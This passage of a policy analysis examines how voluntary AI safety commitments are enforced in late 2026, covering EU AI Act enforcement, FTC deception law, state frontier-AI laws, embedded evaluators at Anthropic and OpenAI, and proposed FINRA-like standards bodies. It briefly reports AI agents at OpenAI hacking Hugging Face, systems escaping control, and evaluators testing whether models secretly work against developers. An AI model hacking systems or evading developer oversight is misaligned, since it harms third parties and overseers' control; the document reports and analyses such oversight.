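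Signatories get easier treatment. The Commission promised to focus on whether they followed the code, and to treat early signers who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Article 101 also requires it to consider commitments under a code when setting fines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

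That accusation goes too far. The Commission did announce consequences for companies that refuse, but they were mostly paperwork and closer questioning. A regulator has an ordinary reason to ask more of a company that has explained less. Meta refused publicly and afterwards had the same legal duties as Google.

A better criticism is that the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it. A gap analysis compares a non-signer's practices with the code, although Articles 53 and 55 require only adequate means of compliance. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office applies that literally, companies that refuse to sign will still have to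 follow most of the code.

The code's requirements can also become more demanding after a company has signed. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office explained that a risk assessment can include information about how people use a model, alongside pre-launch tests. It also set strict conditions for clauses that let a developer argue that its model adds little to existing risks, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A signatory that dislikes such an interpretation can leave, but would then have to prove compliance on its own.

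### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

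The office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

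The document was titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignores such a request or answers it falsely risks a fine under Article 101. The request can therefore give legal weight to a voluntary statement. If a company says publicly that outsiders test its models, the AI Office can ask for details, and the company must answer accurately.

Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a package called the digital omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm COBALT. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It gave model providers no delay, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not amend Articles 53, 55 or 101.

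The package did change Article 56, making the code more securely optional. The original paragraph 6, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", which might have extended the code's effect beyond the companies that signed it. The new paragraph omits that power and has the Commission assess the code, monitor its results and publish its view of whether the code is adequate.

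Another part of the omnibus lets the AI Office directly turn an offer into an obligation. This power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with some exceptions, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A typical case would be a chatbot made by the company that trained its underlying model. The procedure has four steps.

1. The AI Office opens an investigation because it suspects a breach of the Act.
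2. The company offers commitments that would bring it into compliance.
3. The office can accept them in a decision that makes them binding, and close the case. If it finds them inadequate, it must reject them and give reasons.
4. If the company breaks a binding commitment, the office can reopen the case, fine it up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

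Such an offer is voluntary, though the company makes it while under investigation. Article 93 of the Act already allowed something similar for the riskiest models. In both cases the company knows before it commits that the promise will be binding, which is rarely clear when a company signs a pledge at a summit.

### When a false safety claim is illegal in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 53 and 55, so an American regulator usually has to start from what the company said. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, directs the FTC to prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC has to establish three things to show that a practice is deceptive:

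1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. It would have misled consumers who were behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy or use the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. It generally presumes that an explicit claim is material, because companies seldom advertise things they think customers don't care about.

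A promise is harder to challenge as deceptive than a statement of fact. A company's claim that it has hired an auditor is true or false on the day it is published, but a promise to hire one may be honest even if the company later fails to find one. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. The agency has brought such cases since the late 1990s against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

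The penalties are weak at first. For a first deceptive act, the FTC normally gets an order telling the company to stop. It can seek civil penalties if the company breaks that order or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 15, §45*. No such rule covers AI safety audits. The statute sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $53,088 by 2025, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. A court can sometimes order refunds as well, but only if consumers were harmed by conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent.

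The FTC's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, followed this pattern. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC found that the true figure was 53%. According to the law firm Benesch, the company was not fined but had to stop making the claim, notify its customers and submit to monitoring. A second violation can cost much more. In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises without fining the company, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

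### The FTC investigation and the Accord

On September 30, 2026, the day after six companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation therefore did not begin as an attempt to enforce the Accord.

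The FTC is examining whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that escaped control. It planned to send formal demands for information and to seek testimony from top executives. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. At the end of October, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) still described the demands for documents and testimony as expected.

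Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, went further than the Cato Institute and wrote that the FTC can, not just might, enforce commitments like the Accord. The argument is that the companies told the public, not just the president, what they would do. People may choose a product partly because they believe these commitments, so a company that ignores its commitment may have misled its customers.

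The Accord's wording supports arguments both for and against treating it as a promise. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the Accord, pointed out that it uses "should" throughout, which reads more like advice than a promise. But the Accord also contains the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A reasonable customer could take that as a promise.

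The deadlines announced on December 3 are a weaker basis for a case, because the White House posted them. The FTC would have to show that a company had adopted the dates as its own, which would be much easier if the company had repeated them on its website or announced that it had met them.

Materiality could also be hard to prove. A hospital choosing an AI system may well care whether an outsider has checked the developer's controls, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners may not. The presumption that explicit claims are material would help the FTC, but a company could try to rebut it.

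The largest obstacle is political, because private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act and section 5 has force only when the agency chooses to use it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, urged people to take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police* quotes her as saying that the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, had made it plain that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. If she is right, Trump, who called the Accord morally binding, will decide whether the FTC enforces it.

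Ferguson's record is mixed. He dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later set the order aside. But that dispute was about how customers might use a general-purpose tool, whereas a false claim about an audit would be the company's own act. DiResta explained in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC under Ferguson has continued to pursue deceptive claims about AI products. Ferguson said in September that it was not yet time for new AI laws, which gives him a reason to show that the existing ones work.

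Cato also asked whether a good audit would protect a company from government legal action. Section 5 offers no such protection. An audit could help a company show that its claims were accurate, but it wouldn't stop the FTC from challenging a claim the auditor hadn't examined.

### State laws that make companies keep to their own frameworks

Under section 5, a company can stay silent, and it usually isn't fined for a first deception. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses both weaknesses. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

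The company decides much of what the framework contains, but the framework must cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of third parties to assess risks. The company can change the framework, including by dropping a promise, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

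New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar plan. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

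Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, a developer covered by these state laws may have to describe how it uses outside assessors but can decide how much to use them.

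### An auditor nobody hired

Suppose Harbour, the fictional developer, has signed the Accord. It has annual turnover of €10 billion, sells its models in Europe and the United States, and is large enough for the state laws to apply. On December 30, 2026, it announces on its website that it has hired an independent external auditor to check its controls against cyberattacks and biological weapons. In fact, two firms have sent proposals, but Harbour has signed with neither.

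Any penalty would have to come from outside the Accord, and would depend on where Harbour made the claim and to whom.

| Who could act | What they would have to prove | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The claim was false, likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and material to them. | No civil penalty for a first violation. After a final order, up to $53,088 per violation, counted daily if it continues. |
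| California's attorney general | The claim was materially false and concerned Harbour's management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework. | $1 million per violation |
| New York's attorney general | Harbour made a false statement covered by the RAISE Act on or after January 1, 2027. | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
| European Commission | Harbour, intentionally or through negligence, gave the AI Office false information in reply to a formal request, or breached Article 53 or 55. | €300 million (3% of €10 billion) |

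California has the most direct case. The announcement concerns dangers that SB 53 covers, and Harbour could hardly claim good faith because it knew it had no contract. If an employee had honestly mistaken a proposal for a signed agreement, the good-faith exemption might apply. New York could do nothing about the December announcement, but it could act if Harbour repeated the claim in its published framework in January. The Illinois audit duty would not yet apply.

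The European maximum fine is by far the largest, but it doesn't apply to the announcement itself. The AI Act doesn't require companies to hire the auditor described in the Accord, and the Commission has no general power to fine a company for an untrue post about one. Harbour would become liable if it repeated the false claim when the AI Office asked about its external evaluations. It could also be liable if it had relied on those evaluations to show compliance with Article 55. A fine near the maximum would be unlikely for one false answer, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

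Harbour would face much less legal risk if it admitted on January 4 that it had missed the deadline, because it would then have made no false statement about having an auditor. The FTC would have to show that the original promise was misleading, and California could act only if Harbour's own framework had committed it to an external auditor by that date. Under these laws, regulators can punish a company far more easily for covering up a failure than for failing. They should welcome this difference because they need to know which companies missed the date.

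The fines may still be too small to deter lying. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, a company that cared only about a single $1 million fine would save $4 million by lying. The attorney general could increase the total fine by treating each repetition of the lie as a separate violation, and bad publicity could cost Harbour more than any fine. Still, a company with billions in revenue is unlikely to hire an auditor just to avoid paying $1 million.

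### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

Some lawyers would advise Harbour never again to promise to have an auditor by a fixed date. If a company can be penalised for breaking a specific promise but not a vague one, it has a reason to write only "we will work towards independent assessment". Enforcement could then produce more accurate statements but fewer useful commitments.

Companies already behave somewhat like this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. There may be good administrative reasons for the split, but it also limits which promises California can enforce. SB 53 gives every developer a similar incentive to limit its enforceable promises. A developer that promises monthly tests in its framework risks a fine if it misses a month, and it can avoid that risk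 by promising "appropriate" tests instead.

However, removing enforcement would not necessarily make promises more specific. The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalties, yet some were too vague to check. Legal risk is only one reason to make vague promises, which are also easier to keep, easier to agree on with competitors and less embarrassing to break.

The objection is strongest against deception law, because section 5 doesn't require a company to promise anything. It is weaker against SB 53, which at least prevents a large developer from leaving out the subjects the law lists. It is weakest against the European code, because outside experts wrote the measures and a company can reject a chapter but can't reword it. A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the duty behind the code, so it gains less by not promising.

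Legislators can also make it less risky for companies to be specific. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company that makes an honest mistake, and the Commission's patience with early signatories had a similar effect. Neither protects a company that claims to have an auditor it never hired. False-statement rules should also do little to discourage detailed reports on work a company has already done, because the company can avoid liability by telling the truth.

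A legislature can require the most important measures without waiting for companies to make specific promises. Once the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, Harbour would have to hire an auditor even if it deleted every mention of one from its website.

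## Safety oversight handed to private bodies

Neither the Illinois law nor the White House Accord puts a state inspector in a developer's offices. Both leave the checking to private auditors.

Private bodies are taking on other parts of oversight too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an organisation that would set testing standards for the industry, and a British charity drafted the Dumfries House Principles. The independence of such bodies depends partly on who pays them, who picks them and who decides what they can publish.

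### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Outside testers have usually seen a model only for a week or two before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can observe a model during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12, 2026 to bring in such evaluators. Six days later the company announced the first, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

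Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate Claude, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so if its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues help to sell. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a story from the American public broadcaster NPR carried by KNKX, pointed out that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

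The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, avoids most of that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on October 15, 2026, that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It also reported that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team finds.

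METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction was unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

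Those terms followed hard bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

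Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement. But METR has more freedom to disclose its findings than American bank examiners, who generally have to keep theirs confidential.

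METR had already published two reviews on November 5, based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this work as separate from the embedded programme, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The terms were also looser than the programme's, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

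METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to redact to withhold "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and people who want AI development to slow down could even count it as a safety reason. But readers had to take METR's word for much of the analysis, and McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

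METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. It added that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. These findings came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so the company had good reason to prefer a less critical review. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish findings the company would not welcome.

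### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month the company set out seven principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations.

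Each organisation has a limited task. Apollo Research will look for signs that OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one very large training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

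According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The most detailed published terms are Apollo's, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

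A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Suppose an engineer at Harbour tells an assessor that the company switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor could publish this only if Harbour formally confirmed it or the assessor verified it independently, for example from computer logs. If Harbour declined to confirm it and the logs were missing, the assessor could report only that Harbour had declined a request and that this limited the conclusions. The rule protects a company from unverified staff claims, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' testimony.

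| Evaluator and host | What it can examine | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an internal risk assessor sees | Redactions in categories agreed beforehand |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | Redactions of confidential information; special rule for staff statements |
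| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and related monitoring records | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests and selected models, for six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Critics thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships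 with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, described watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised that access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" As thezvi also pointed out, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

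Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) denied that the assessors were independent. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair about the choice of questions, because OpenAI agreed the scope of each assessment and controls much of the assessors' access. It is less fair about the results, because Apollo and METR can reach conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, and Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unwelcome.

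### Why evaluators accept these terms

An evaluator that finds a company's terms too restrictive can refuse them, but then it won't get access to the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For SecureBio's work on the Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four.

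Money is only one source of conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models for its research. METR has disclosed that this access, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. These disclosures unfairly make METR look more compromised than evaluators that disclose nothing.

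Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, thought anyone with enough expertise would probably have had contact with the companies. A regulator would face the same shortage of people, but it could set its own timetable.

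The US government has started to rely on this system through the Accord, which sets a December 31 deadline for hiring auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord. The assessments cover only part of what the Accord calls for, because none of the four assignments announced in November covers biological or chemical threats. If officials still count the agreements as meeting the deadline, they will be relying on an examination that nobody has commissioned.

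### How FINRA works

One way to reduce a company's power over its evaluators is to have a common body set the rules for all of them. The usual model in American discussions is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that polices brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its member firms fund it, mostly through fees.

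Federal securities law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general brokerage business. A firm can therefore generally avoid membership only by staying out of brokerage, and a firm that FINRA expels loses most or all of its business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA closely. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, when Congress set up this system, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

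### The plans for an AI standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version on July 14, 2026. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to a standards body, which would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

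The White House was already considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Silicon Valley leaders had complained about the government's ad hoc moves that June, so the proposal would have given them more certainty and more say. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's version. But the president had not yet reviewed the administration's plan, and nobody had settled how to fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

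On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were setting up a safety body on their own, "without government oversight". According to Stan's summary of the report, they had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. At the time, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

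| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, mostly through fees | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, for nearly all brokers | Not at first; later, to release models in the US | No |
| Who reviews its rules? | SEC | The federal government would oversee the body | No government agency |
| What happens to a company that breaks them? | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | Eventually, it could lose access to the US market | Not set out |

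Like FINRA, the Standards Authority would be privately owned and have a role in writing rules, but it would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and public supervision. Compulsory membership lets FINRA discipline firms that don't want to cooperate, and public supervision lets an outside body overrule FINRA when it treats a firm unfairly. Without these features, the Authority's closest precedent is the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years.

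The Standards Authority could still gain real influence by certifying auditors, because nobody has defined who qualifies as an external auditor under the Accord. If its certificate became the usual qualification, three of the Accord's signers would have a large say in who may audit them.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three specialists including former chief AI officials at the NSA and NIST, compared companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such influence by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry. The article recommended going further for AI by letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. It also warned that an independent body without guaranteed access to models can evaluate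 only what companies let it see.

### When a private body may hold public power

The Standards Authority needs no permission from Congress to publish rules for companies that choose to follow them. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, however, developers would have to go through the body before selling a model, and American courts limit how far the government can give private parties that kind of power.

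The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal set maximum working hours for the whole industry if representatives of more than half the miners agreed. A coal company could formally decline to join the industry code, but the law taxed coal at 15% and refunded nine-tenths of the tax to companies that joined, so members paid 1.5%. The Supreme Court struck the law down, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private businesses whose interests might be opposed to those of their competitors.

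Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a government commission. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the industry's boards worked under the commission's authority. FINRA rests on the same principle. The Court also applied it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), approving a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say.

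Sometimes a court must first decide whether a body is private. *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned Amtrak, the passenger railway, which had helped write performance standards that affected the freight companies whose tracks it uses. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not part of the government. The Supreme Court nonetheless held that Amtrak counted as governmental when judging whether the standards were valid, because of the government's control over it. The government owned most of its stock, the president appointed most of its board, and Congress set many of its goals and supplied large subsidies. The same reasoning could apply to an AI standards body if its founders called it private but officials appointed its board and directed its work. The rule against private delegation would then not apply, but the body would be subject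 to the constitutional limits on government bodies.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) shows how much supervision can matter. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but the expulsion could have taken effect and destroyed the firm before the SEC had looked at the case. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but it let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue.

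An AI standards body would face this problem more often than FINRA does. If it refused to clear Harbour's new model, and Harbour couldn't sell the model without clearance, even a correct appeal decision might come too late, because a competitor could release something better during a three-month wait. The *Alpine* ruling concerned a firm's complete exclusion from its industry, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a body holds back one product. But a careful legislature would probably have an agency review such refusals before they did lasting damage. The agency would also need people who understood the tests, or it would end up approving whatever the body sent it.

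### Competitors who agree on safety limits

A body with no government power avoids these constitutional problems but is more exposed to antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing methods for finding dangerous behaviour in models should usually carry little legal risk. An agreement to delay releases or slow down research is much riskier, because a court may see it as competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

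An agreement among AI developers to slow down is plausible. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on September 12, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the sentiment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Each of them can slow down alone and say so in public, but they would need a good legal defence if they agreed among themselves to do it.

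A safety justification may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a trade association couldn't overrule that decision. AI companies could argue that their case is different, since a shared test of whether models help people make biological weapons leaves the companies free to compete on price and nearly everything else, and customers might buy more AI if they trusted it. This argument is stronger for minimum tests than for a general slowdown.

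How a body makes its rules also matters. Cohere's complaint that the big American developers are forming a cartel is partly about who gets a vote. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected political activity, even though local governments often turned the association's standards into law. If the Standards Authority set requirements that only three companies could afford to meet, smaller developers could make a similar complaint.

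A 2004 law gives some protection to standards organisations that notify the government of their work. Courts must weigh the benefits of their activity instead of condemning it automatically, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple amount. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. They could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would sue over a particular plan, but its answer would not bind private plaintiffs.

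Public supervision would also help with antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the fixed commissions that stockbrokers charged, because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. Supervision by an agency would not automatically earn an AI body the same treatment, so Congress would do better to grant the exemption explicitly. Still, the companies gave up a possible antitrust defense, as well as public trust, when they went ahead without the federal oversight they had first wanted.

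### A charter from a royal meeting

The Dumfries House Principles involve far less power, since they create no regulator and require no inspections. They still caused some confusion about who was responsible for them. King Charles, Britain's head of state but not its head of government, called the first meeting in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, then ran the discussions and drafted the text.

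Its launch announcement, which IT-Online published, describes "a framework designed to foster a human-centred approach". The foundation credited the King with making the gathering possible and described the principles as human values and limits that people might use to judge their choices. It didn't call them a government initiative.

The companies praised the principles in general terms. Hassabis called them an important initiative, the Associated Press reported. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now leads OpenAI's work with governments, said developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", but he did not say what OpenAI would do differently.

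Press descriptions of the principles varied. The Associated Press called them "guidelines", while Mynet's Turkish account, *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles bu sözlerle duyurdu!*, described them as voluntary and non-binding. LaCasse's headline, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, credits Britain, although the article says that Ditchley drafted the framework and that it was unclear whether it was binding. A reader who saw only the headline would reasonably assume that the British government had negotiated the pledges with the companies.

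The government did take part, but in a smaller way. According to Narayan, the September meeting brought ministers and technology executives together. Ditchley did not name the government representatives who joined the later talks, so they may have been officials rather than ministers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, days after warning Parliament that AI had reached a "tipping point". None of this makes the principles government policy or shows that ministers wrote them. A more accurate headline than LaCasse's would have said that Ditchley published principles after talks with companies and officials.

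There is also little sign that Britain relies on the principles. They require no tests that could replace UK AISI's own, and the government had put off its AI bill long before the King's invitation. That could change if ministers start to cite the principles when MPs ask about the bill, as they have cited the institute's voluntary testing.

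## How reporters, legislators and campaigners test the word "voluntary"

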